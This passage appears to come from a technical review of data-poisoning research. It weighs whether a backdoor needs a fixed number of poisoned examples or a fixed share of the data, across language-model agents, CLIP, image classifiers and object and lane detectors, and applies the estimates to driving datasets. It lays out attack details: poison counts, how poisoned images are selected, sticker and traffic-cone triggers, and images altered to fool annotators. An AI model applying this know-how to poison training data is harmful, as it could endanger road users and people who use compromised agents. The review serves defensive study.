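The figure for a billion examples is far outside the data, since the largest dataset in the fit had 100,000. Three dataset sizes are also too few to establish the shape of a curve that rises so slowly. A straight line in log *n* through the first two rows would instead give a count of 47 at a billion, and a power law through them would give 50, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The larger risk is that training works differently at that scale, for instance because the poisoned examples are too far apart, and no curve fitted to small datasets would reveal that.

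The formula also doesn't match the results it summarises. It puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples within the tested range, while the paper's text gives 50 to 90. Rounding may account for much of the gap, because the formula's base of 0.9 could be a rounded 0.94, which gives 54, 63 and 73 for the three rows. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions fit about equally well, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

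### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can help the attacker, whereas under both rules they are at best harmless. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but another copy of the model can pick up traits by training on such data. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

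Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous because the task and the name always occur together. A model trained only on these examples can learn to associate the trait with the task instead of the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule that out. The one-weight model of a trigger from the gradient argument behaves the same way. Training on a clean frame without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight, but it lowers the score that the rest of the frame gives to the attacker's label. The next poisoned frame then produces a larger error, and more of the correction falls on the trigger's weight.

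Clarke and colleagues formalise this with a small regression model. As the matching clean data grow without limit, the share of the trait that the trigger transmits approaches

*k* / (*k* + *c*)

where *c* expresses how strongly training resists giving weight to the trigger. Only the poison count remains in the formula, so this is the count rule, with success levelling off at a height that *k* determines. With the value of 1,500 that they chose for *c* as an illustration, 250 poisoned examples would transmit 14% of the trait and 5,000 would transmit 77%.

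They saw a related effect in a small image classifier for handwritten digits. They poisoned it with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The patch almost always made the classifier output 7 on new images of those digits, with or without extra clean data. It worked only 9.8% of the time on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they never poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding clean images of the other four digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. If the same is true of road signs, a large supply of clean stop signs could help a sticker learned on stop signs work on other signs too.

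In these experiments, adding clean data also weakened attacks that were barely strong enough. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18% success and 1,500 gave 70%. Clarke and colleagues then kept 500 poisoned lists, with batches of 128, and increased the clean ones from 25,000 to 200,000. The best success rate in each run fell from 10–24% to 0–2%. At 200,000 clean lists, only about one batch in three contained a poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, success stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues ran each setting only twice, but the pattern suggests that an attacker can offset dilution by using moderately more poisoned examples than the bare minimum.

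Batch size had a similar influence. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, no run with batches of 64 or fewer produced a backdoor, while two of three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. Replacing AdamW, a version of Adam, with plain gradient descent stopped the number lists from transmitting any German. That fits the idea that Adam amplifies rare gradients, but doesn't prove it.

Some backdoors can be learned with fewer than one poisoned example per batch on average. If the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment used batches of about 2 million tokens, as Pythia did, its 250 poisoned documents were spread over about 124,000 batches, or roughly one per 500 batches. None of these experiments comes close to the spacing in the billion-frame driving dataset, which was one per 40,000 batches.

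### How the required count depends on the behaviour

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately for a more complicated behaviour. Their model was an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software. Once the system date reached 2026, the backdoor made it add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Each of their 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

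No run installed a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. Yet two runs succeeded with only 15% to 25% of the data poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor requires a minimum fraction of poisoned data.

Pallakonda and colleagues also point out that success did not rise steadily with the poisoned fraction, falling from 22 of 48 runs at 25–35% poison to 6 of 17 at 35–45%. This is weaker evidence, because a dip of that size could easily be chance, and success did rise over the whole range, from 0 of 18 runs to 4 of 4. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and runs with more data also trained for more steps.

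The threshold is also not sharp. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who wants reliable success needs considerably more poisoned examples than the minimum.

Clean data again helped confine the behaviour to requests with the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. In a large driving dataset, clean frames would vastly outnumber a few hundred poisoned ones, so the attacker would get this concealment without extra effort.

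Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an even more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

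All five of their runs with 250 poisoned documents ended at 0%. Four runs with 2,500 ended between 0% and 1.4%. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model reached 93% when the trigger was a type of file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string. The runs at lower counts used a single seed each.

This result is compatible with the count rule, since Hu and colleagues did not hold the model fixed while they varied the clean data, but it does show that the required count is not always 250. In the failed cases, the backdoor may never have formed or later training may have removed it, and the results don't show which. Their poisoned documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment.

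The way the poisoned text presented the behaviour also made a large difference. With the file-path trigger, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 93% success rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced only 3% with the same share of the text poisoned.

*PoisonForge* (2026) reports an attack that used 10 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000. The attack was meant to make models mention a chosen entity whenever they did one type of writing task. It succeeded 39% of the time on average across 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. For 11 of the models, the success rate exceeded 70% in the setting where each was most vulnerable.

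| Behaviour | Stage poisoned | Too few | Enough | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention an entity in one task | Fine-tuning | Not reported | 10, for some versions | *PoisonForge* |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning | Depends on learning rate | 20 to 90 for 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Write gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| Answer in German, learned from number lists | Fine-tuning | 400 | 1,500 for 70% success | Clarke and colleagues |
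| Add a hidden command | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Often 1,000 or more | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Run an attacker's script after clean training | Pretraining | 2,500 | About 500,000 for 93% in 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |

Complexity explains only part of these differences, because the models, triggers and definitions of success also vary. Answering in German was the target behavior in two cases, and it took far more examples when the training data contained only hints of it.

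### From documents to frames

A poisoned document gives the model far more training targets chosen by the attacker than a poisoned frame does. In the gibberish experiment, each random token after the trigger was a separate target, so 250 documents supplied roughly 160,000 targets. A frame in a classifier's training set supplies one label, and in a detector's training set the attacker may have altered only one box among many.

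If the number of gradient steps matters most, the comparison is more favourable to the attacker, because a document and a frame each contribute to about one step per epoch. The Pythia results on batch density and the GPT-3.5 runs, in which 50 to 90 short answers were enough, both suggest that the number of steps does matter most. But a detector's loss also covers many correct boxes in the same frame as the altered box, and no language experiment shows how much they interfere with it.

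Image models usually train for many epochs, while language-model pretraining usually passes over most text once. Clarke and colleagues compared single and repeated passes over the data, keeping the number of training steps the same. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave 84% success. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones gave 72% and 77% in two sets of runs. Repeating examples thus achieved most of the effect of using ten times as many different ones, at least for examples as uniform as lists of numbers.

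If that holds for images, an attacker could succeed with fewer distinct poisoned frames when the developer trains on a small dataset for 50 epochs than when the developer trains on a billion frames for only one or two epochs.

To misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a model only has to choose a different answer from a short list it already uses. This is closer to switching languages than to composing a hidden command, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed is towards the lower end of the table. Making a driving model perform a specific manoeuvre at a specific moment may need many more.

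The greatest difference is in the triggers. The gibberish and language-switching experiments used strings that practically never occur in ordinary text, the clean number lists never contained the name Michael, and the clean agent conversations all carried dates before 2026. These runs therefore test the count rule without clean counterexamples, which is the case where theory most favours it. None measures how quickly the required count rises when the trigger is an everyday object such as a traffic cone.

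## Image classifiers and image-text models

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, held the number of poisoned images fixed while varying the size of the dataset, which separates the effect of that number from the effect of the poisoned share of the data. Their models are old and small by current standards, but few researchers have repeated the test, so it remains the main direct evidence for images.

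They attacked CLIP, OpenAI's method for training a model on pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for captions. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

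Carlini and Terzis pasted a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the picture, onto various images and gave each a caption that mentioned the target class. They added these to Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the set, the attack success rate was 50%.

### A fixed count in a growing dataset

Estimating success rates was expensive. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. For their other experiments, they used a less noisy measure that needed only eight models per setting. If a backdoor works, any two images with the patch should have similar embeddings, whatever else they show. The backdoor z-score measures how unusual that similarity is:

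*z* = (mean similarity of triggered pairs − mean similarity of ordinary pairs) / standard deviation for ordinary pairs

With 300 poisoned images in 3 million, the mean similarity was 0.78 for triggered pairs and about 0.1 for ordinary ones, a difference of five standard deviations. The paper's formula divides by the variance, but that would give a score of about 37, so the reported scores evidently use the standard deviation. A score of five corresponds to only the 50% success rate above.

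They then cut the dataset down to as few as 50,000 images and compared two poison counts:

| Training images | 300 poisoned images | 75 poisoned images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | Full strength (0.6%) | Full strength (0.15%) |
| 1 million | Full strength (0.03%) | Full strength (0.0075%) |
| 2 million | Full strength (0.015%) | Weaker (0.004%) |
| 3 million | Full strength (0.01%) | Weaker (0.0025%) |

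With 300 poisoned images, sixty times more clean data had no measurable effect on the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis suggest that once the number of poisoned images passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

The table alone doesn't exclude the fraction rule, though. If a backdoor needed 0.005% of the dataset, 300 images would be enough at every size in the table, while 75 would be enough at 1 million and too few at 2 million, which matches the results. The two rules give different predictions for small datasets. With 50,000 images, the fraction rule would require only two or three poisoned ones, but the experiment did not test counts that low.

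Carlini and Terzis do not explain why the backdoor with 75 poisoned images weakened. With batches of 1,024, about one batch in 13 contained a poisoned image at 1 million training images, and one in 26 at 2 million. The gibberish backdoor in language models survived much wider spacing between poisoned examples. One possible reason is the optimiser, since Carlini and Terzis report using gradient descent with momentum, which does not amplify rare gradients as Adam does. They also used weight decay, which makes a backdoor depend on the poisoning rate in long runs.

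Every model trained for 30 epochs, so training used each poisoned image 30 times, or 9,000 uses for 300 images. If repeating poisoned images works nearly as well as adding different ones, as it did for the number lists in language models, a model trained for a single epoch might need thousands of poisoned frames to learn the same backdoor.

### A fixed rate in a growing dataset

The opposite experiment keeps the poisoning rate constant and lets the number of poisoned images grow with the dataset. Under the fraction rule, the attack's success rate should stay the same. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* with four attacks on CIFAR-10, always poisoning 1% of the images.

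All four attacks leave the labels correct, unlike the simpler method in *BadNets*, which adds a sticker to images and changes their labels. Only two of the four are backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images so that their ordinary features are harder to use, then adds a patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned images don't show the patch, but the attacker alters them so that the network's internal features resemble those of a patched image. The other two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image.

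| Poisoned images / training images | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 500 | 6% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30% | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68% | 62% | 80% | 43% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92% | 53% | 78% | 26% |

The attacks show no common trend. The clean-label backdoor rarely worked with 200 poisoned images and nearly always worked with 500, which is consistent with needing a minimum of several hundred. The convex polytope attack became much less successful even though the attacker had 100 times as many poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the percentage of poisoned data is not a useful measure of an attacker's budget when datasets differ in size.

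Their results are weaker evidence for any particular replacement. A network trained from scratch on 500 images is a poor classifier, so the quality of the model changed along with the poison count. The training recipe also mattered at least as much as dataset size. When they normalised the data and added standard random flips and crops, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1%. When they ran all four attacks in the same setup, neither backdoor's success rate exceeded 10% at any dataset size.

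A more recent experiment on CLIP more clearly supports a minimum count. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned captions instead of pictures, so that a search containing a trigger word or sentence returned images from the attacker's chosen class. With the poisoning rate fixed, the attack's success rose quickly once the dataset was large enough to contain sufficient poisoned samples, then levelled off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the poisoned fraction matters, since the small datasets should then have been just as vulnerable.

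The required number also depended on the data. In a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned samples were enough for a target image to appear among the top ten results in over 80% of triggered searches. In a million pairs from YFCC, which has noisier captions, the word trigger required 75 samples and the sentence trigger 250. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise makes any association harder to learn, including the one between the trigger and the target image.

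Together, the fixed-count and fixed-rate experiments suggest that an image backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and that an attack using close to that number can weaken as more clean data is added. They don't show how the minimum changes in datasets larger than 3 million images.

Few image studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the number of poisoned images and the dataset size independently, and none is comparable to the work of Souly and colleagues on language models. Most papers still vary only the poisoning rate. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 1% with 5% in models that answer questions about pictures, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers rates such as 5% and 10%, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses 5%, 10% and 20%. Two papers on removing backdoors from CLIP, *Neural Antidote* (2025)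 and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), both use 1,500 poisoned image-text pairs out of 500,000.

*Phantasia* (2026) reports that, on a task of answering questions about pictures, raising the number of poisoned samples from 1,000 to 3,000 increased the success rate only from 73.1% to 73.3%. This suggests 1,000 was already more than enough, but the experiment didn't test whether more clean data would raise the number needed.

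Comparing attacks by poisoning rate can also make similar attacks look very different. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe CLIP as extremely vulnerable because an attacker needs to poison only 0.01% of its data, compared with 1% to 10% for ordinary classifiers. But 0.01% of 3 million images is 300, and 1% of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 is 500. Much of the gap in rates may come from the size of the datasets researchers used.

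### Trigger placement and model size

In the dataset-size experiment with CLIP, Carlini and Terzis put the patch in the top-left corner of every poisoned image. They also tried random positions in the full dataset of 3 million images. With 75 poisoned images, fixed placement gave a z-score of 2.5 when the test images had the patch in the same corner, while random placement gave a score close to zero.

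If the patch is always in the same corner of the picture, the model can learn a narrow association between that corner and the target class, but if the placement is random, it has to recognise the pattern wherever it appears. A patch of this size has over 43,000 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image, so 75 examples rarely share a position.

Above about 300 poisoned images, the order reversed and random placement produced a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image. A likely reason is that when the patch's position varies, the poisoned images have only its pattern in common.

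A sticker on a road sign changes position and apparent size from frame to frame, so an attack on driving data resembles random trigger placement. A count of 75 poisoned examples is therefore unrealistically low for a physical trigger. Carlini and Terzis did not vary the dataset size with random placement, so their results don't show how the count for such a trigger would change with dataset size.

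The trigger must also cover enough pixels. With 75 poisoned images, a 2-by-2-pixel patch failed, a 4-by-4 patch began to work, and a 16-by-16 patch worked better. Larger patches brought no significant improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar effect in CIFAR-10's much smaller images, where the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a 3-by-3 patch and 69% with an 8-by-8 patch. Frames in which a sticker is far from the camera may therefore add little to the effective poison count.

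Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to attack. They never obtained a backdoor in a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. This fits the theory that a backdoor needs spare capacity. A developer who enlarges the model along with the dataset may therefore lose some of the protection that extra clean data would provide.

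### Why some poisoned images count for more

Some poisoned images contribute far more to a backdoor than others, so a count of them is an incomplete measure. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, measured these differences using forgetting events, in which a model assigns a poisoned image the attacker's label at one point in training and a different label at the next.

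In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 66% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events. Xia and colleagues then removed poisoned images, starting with the least forgotten, and trained again. The attack's success rate barely changed until they had removed 40% of the poisoned images, whereas it fell from the start when they removed them at random.

The gradient argument offers an explanation, because a poisoned image continues to strengthen the trigger only if the model keeps failing to assign it the attacker's label. Adding more poisoned images mostly increased the number that the model never forgot, while the number it forgot more than once stayed roughly the same.

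Xia and colleagues selected images that models tended to forget and matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images. When the attacker did not know the victim's architecture or training settings, the method needed 9% to 59% fewer poisoned images than random selection. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, a follow-up by Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), refined the method. With poisoned images equal to 1% of the clean data, the refined version achieved 92.3% success on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.1% for random selection.

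Li and colleagues found that the advantage of selecting images came from the combination of image and trigger, so a good choice for one trigger may not suit another. An image that is difficult to classify is not necessarily valuable to the attacker. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ranked images by how uncertain a normally trained model was about them, but random selection did at least as well as this ranking in most cases.

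Careful selection therefore reduces the count by a little more than half at best. That reduction is small compared with the gap between the two rules at a billion frames. Selection also requires similar data and the ability to train models on it. An insider might have both, but someone who leaves an object by the roadside can't choose which frames will show it.

### Dividing by the data on one concept

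Besides counting poisoned samples or taking their share of the whole dataset, one could compare their number with the amount of clean data about the thing under attack. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue for this comparison in *Nightshade*, for models that generate pictures from text. Their attack corrupts an ordinary concept without a separate trigger, so that a request for a dog produces a cat.

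To do this, the attacker has to outweigh the training data about dogs, since pictures of buildings or boats do little to counteract the poison. Even common concepts make up a small part of a large dataset. Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

They first tried plain mislabelling, pairing pictures of one thing with captions about another. They trained a model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. Adding 500 mislabelled examples corrupted 77% of the generated images, and adding 1,000 corrupted 92%. Those 1,000 examples were 0.1% of the dataset but equal to 44% of the number of clean examples related to the concept.

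An optimised version, whose poisoned images look normal to people, needed far fewer examples. When Shan and colleagues added clean data related to the concept, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of those data, so the fraction rule held within a single concept. This fits the clean-counterexample argument, because the concept is effectively the trigger and every correct picture of a dog is a counterexample.

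Three existing models had already trained on an average of 986,000 examples related to each concept, so by the 2% rule an attack would need almost 20,000 poisoned examples. But when the researchers continued training on 100,000 new pairs, 1,000 simple mislabelled examples were enough for over 90% success. If concepts were about as common in the new data as in the old, those pairs contained only about 160 clean examples of each. The number of poisoned examples needed thus seems to depend more on the data in the current update than on everything the model has trained on. A fleet operator who updates a model on small batches of new recordings could be exposed in the same way.

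For road objects, the argument gives low counts. The German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, according to Wu and colleagues, or an average of 912 per class. If the ratios from image generation applied, an attacker would need about 18 optimised images or 400 mislabelled ones to corrupt an average class. The next table applies the same ratios to a hypothetical object that appears in one frame in 100,000:

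| Training frames | Clean frames with the object | Poisoned frames at 2% | Poisoned frames at 44% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 20 | 440 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 200 | 4,400 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 2,000 | 44,000 |

In a dataset of a billion frames, a few hundred poisoned frames could be enough to corrupt detection of this rare object, while an attack on an object that appears in every hundredth frame would need 200,000 even at a ratio of 2%. The requirement still grows in proportion to the dataset, so more recordings help the defender if they include more examples of the object. The ratios are uncertain for driving because a detector learns from boxes and classes instead of captions. The lowest counts in the table may also be below the minimum that any attack needs.

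The argument also applies only to attacks on the object as a whole. If a model misreads every example of a rare sign, a developer can discover the fault by testing the model on a few ordinary photographs of the sign. That test would miss a backdoor that requires a sticker on the sign. Clean frames without the sticker are not counterexamples to the backdoor, so the 2% ratio doesn't apply, and the attacker needs only the minimum count of poisoned frames.

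In a small dataset, the sign can still be too rare to attack if the attacker can alter existing frames but not add new ones. If the sign appears in one frame in 100,000, a dataset of 1 million frames has only about ten that show it, so the attacker can't poison 250. A dataset of 1 billion frames has about 10,000, which is 40 times 250.

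## Object and lane detectors

Poison counts are harder to compare for detectors than for classifiers, because one poisoned frame can carry very different amounts of false training.

One reason is that attackers differ in how many objects they alter per image. COCO is a standard set of everyday photographs, with 118,287 training images, 80 object classes and about seven labelled objects per image. When Dunnett and colleagues reproduced BadDet, an older misclassification attack, they altered one object in each poisoned image. The 1,779 poisoned images in *CIS-BA* contain 3,645 pairs of objects that match its trigger, and one attack in *Attacking by Aligning* puts five triggers into every poisoned image.

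Detectors also predict far more boxes than there are objects, so training needs a rule for matching predictions to labels. Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several predictions to one object, while DINO and YOLO match only one, according to Dunnett and colleagues. A single altered label therefore changes the training target for one prediction in some detectors and for several overlapping predictions in others.

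Finally, the background acts as a class that nobody labels. The classic YOLO detectors divide an image into a grid, and each cell outputs a confidence *C* that it contains an object. For a cell with no labelled object, the target is zero and the loss includes

λ × (*C* − 0)²

where λ sets how much background errors matter. If an object has no box, training penalises the detector for finding it. It makes no difference whether an annotator overlooked a pedestrian or an attacker deleted the box.

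### What the labels teach

The attack on COCO that uses the fewest poisoned images makes a detector report objects that don't exist. *Attacking by Aligning* pasted a patch of coloured noise onto every hair dryer in the training set and left the labels unchanged. The paper gives only a rate, 0.16% of images, which works out at about 189. With the patch on empty background in test images, four detectors reported a hair dryer there 92% to 99% of the time. If a car's detector reported a nonexistent pedestrian on a motorway, the car could brake suddenly.

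So few images were probably enough because hair dryers are rare and hard to recognise. The patch was on all of them, which made it the best clue available. The attack also worked with toasters and scissors, but the experiments did not include a common class such as people. A detector can learn to recognise people from a very large number of examples, so it is less likely to rely on a patch, and making it detect phantom pedestrians might take more poisoned frames.

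The paper's disappearance attack also leaves the labels unchanged, but puts the patches on empty background. The detector learns to treat the patch as background, so it misses objects that have the patch on them. This attack needed far more poisoned images. With 1% of COCO poisoned, or about 1,200 images, YOLOv3 missed 44% of the objects with a patch. With 5%, or about 5,900 images, it missed 93%. Even when every training image contained patches, Faster R-CNN missed only 77%, and DETR, an early transformer-based detector, missed 51%.

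The gradient argument suggests why. A detector that has learned the basics already gives an empty wall a confidence near zero. A patch on the wall therefore leaves almost no error to correct, and the trigger's weight barely changes. The paper reports that the disappearance backdoor formed faster, with a high success rate after one epoch. It suggests this is because the patch resembles the simple textures of many backgrounds. But one epoch of that run contained thousands of poisoned images, compared with 189 for the hair dryers, so the speed doesn't show that disappearance is easier to learn.

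An attacker could put the same pattern on walls and lamp posts, and honest annotators would correctly draw no box around it, which is exactly the labeling this attack needs. Matching the experiment, though, would require the developer to select thousands of frames that each show the pattern several times.

Removing the box of an object that carries the trigger should teach the detector more per frame, because the detector finds the object at first and so makes a large error. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested this on people in COCO by setting their boxes to zero size, with a picture of a face as the trigger. The attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 58% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, 78% at 2%, 86% at 10% and 90% at 50%.

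Those rates don't convert into a number of frames. The paper's formula divides attacked boxes by all boxes, but people account for less than a third of the boxes in COCO, so a rate of 50% would be impossible under that definition. Depending on what the denominator was, 1% could mean about 1,200 images or more than 8,000 individual people.

The trigger's design mattered more than a tenfold change in the poisoning rate. Qian and colleagues scaled their trigger, a face, to the size of each person, as it would appear on a T-shirt at different distances. The scaled trigger succeeded 58% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, while the older BadDet method, with a trigger of fixed size, succeeded only 20% of the time at 10%.

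The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of ordinary objects: a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only the labels and does not edit the images. COCO contains 1,779 images with this arrangement. The researchers relabelled the people in these images as stop signs, or deleted their bounding boxes, and fine-tuned two YOLO detectors for 10 or 15 epochs. Both attacks worked on about 99% of the frames in six test videos.

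In tests with fewer poisoned images, the attack's success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,065 images. This figure may overstate the minimum needed, because the other umbrella images would have counteracted the backdoor if they stayed in the training set with correct labels.

*SSL-OTA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower poisoning rates for an attack that makes detectors classify people as dogs. The attack succeeded 74.8% of the time at a rate of 0.001, apparently on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has about 5,000 images for training and validation. That would be at most five poisoned images. But in this version of the attack, the victim starts from an image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, that already contains the backdoor. The attacker built it in using a separate set of about 60,000 images, with the trigger on every person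 in them. The five images only added to this existing backdoor, so they are not the total number of poisoned images the attack used.

Wang and colleagues also tested poisoned data alone. On about 58,000 COCO images, a poisoning rate of 0.5% gave an attack success rate of 70%. That is about 290 poisoned images if the 0.5% refers to the whole set, and fewer if it refers only to images that show people.

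### Lane detectors

A lane detector marks the lines that bound each lane. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, attacked four lane detectors and, unusually, reported how many images they poisoned. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying on its side, at a set position in the next lane. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset for lane detection, and redrew a lane boundary in the wrong direction.

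The error here is the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the predicted lanes. On test images with the cones, clean models had an average error of 1° to 3°. With 20 poisoned training images, the average error was 16° to 25°, depending on the model, and with 100 it was 21° to 25°. The smallest count tested, 20 images or 0.55% of the dataset, already produced most of the effect, so the minimum needed could be lower.

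These averages come from 50 test images with the trigger, which don't count toward the number of poisoned frames. They don't measure how often the attack worked, since an average of 20° could come from a moderate error in every image or a large one in half of them. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but the results include only angles.

Twenty images is a very low count, probably because a lane detector produces only a few lines per image, so one wrong boundary makes up a large part of the frame's training signal. TuSimple is also small, so its images probably repeat many times during training.

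Han and colleagues designed a second version to pass human inspection. Developers usually shrink images before training, and an attacker who knows the scaling method can alter scattered pixels so that the image changes when it shrinks. An annotator viewing the full-size image sees an ordinary right-hand bend with correct labels. After shrinking, the image shows a left-hand bend with two cones but keeps the labels for the right-hand bend. They made such images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends and obtained average errors of 21° to 35°.

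Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add realistic mud or cones to the road at the points where the lane detector was most sensitive. They worked mainly with CULane, which has 88,000 training images. One of their attacks shifts every lane sideways by 60 pixels. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it succeeded 64% of the time with one model and 68% with another. At 3%, it succeeded 72% and 75% of the time, and higher rates added little.

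Liao and colleagues equate a 1% poisoning rate with 177 images, but 1% of the 88,000 images in the dataset is 880. They may have trained on a subset, since 177 is 1% of about a fifth of the dataset.

Their success rate also has a lower practical maximum than most. It is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. The same models placed only 75% to 80% of points correctly on clean CULane images, so an attack success rate of 74% on that dataset is close to the maximum. On TuSimple, where clean accuracy is about 97%, the attack reached 90% or more with three of the four models.

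### The counts behind the rates

The table lists the number of poisoned training images for each reported rate. When a paper gives only the rate, the number is the rate multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Attack and source | Training images | Reported rate | Poisoned images | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False hair dryers, *Attacking by Aligning* | 118,287 | 0.16% of images | About 190 | 92–99% |
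| Disappearance, patches on background, *Attacking by Aligning* | 118,287 | 1% of images | About 1,200 | 44% (YOLOv3) |
| Same attack | 118,287 | 5% of images | About 5,900 | 93% (YOLOv3) |
| Disappearance, person's T-shirt, *TransCAB* | 14,041 | 0.14% of images | 20 | Over 80% |
| Disappearance, face on person, Qian and colleagues | 118,287 | 1%, probably of boxes | Unclear | 58% |
| Person under umbrella becomes stop sign, *CIS-BA* | 118,287 | 0.9% of images | About 1,065 | Levels off |
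| Person becomes dog, Wang and colleagues | About 58,000 | 0.5%, denominator unclear | 290 or fewer | 70% |
| Same attack with a backdoored encoder | About 5,000 | 0.1%, denominator unclear | 5 or fewer, plus the encoder | 74.8% |
| Lanes bend, Han and colleagues | 3,626 | 0.55% of images | 20 | 16–25° average error |
| Lanes shift, Liao and colleagues | 88,000, or a subset | 1% of images | 177 or 880 | 64–68% |

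The highest count for disappearance attacks is about 300 times the lowest. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the triggers. A T-shirt covers a large part of the person it hides, while the patches in *Attacking by Aligning* appeared only on background during training and were at most a fifth as wide and as tall as the objects they later hid. A single required count for detectors therefore means little without a description of the trigger and the labels.

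None of these studies varied the poison count and the dataset size independently. They changed the poisoning rate within one dataset, or used several datasets that also differed in content. *CIS-BA* used a rate of 0.9%, or about 1,065 frames. In a dataset of a billion frames, the same attack would need 9 million poisoned frames if the required fraction is constant, but still about 1,065 if the required count is constant.

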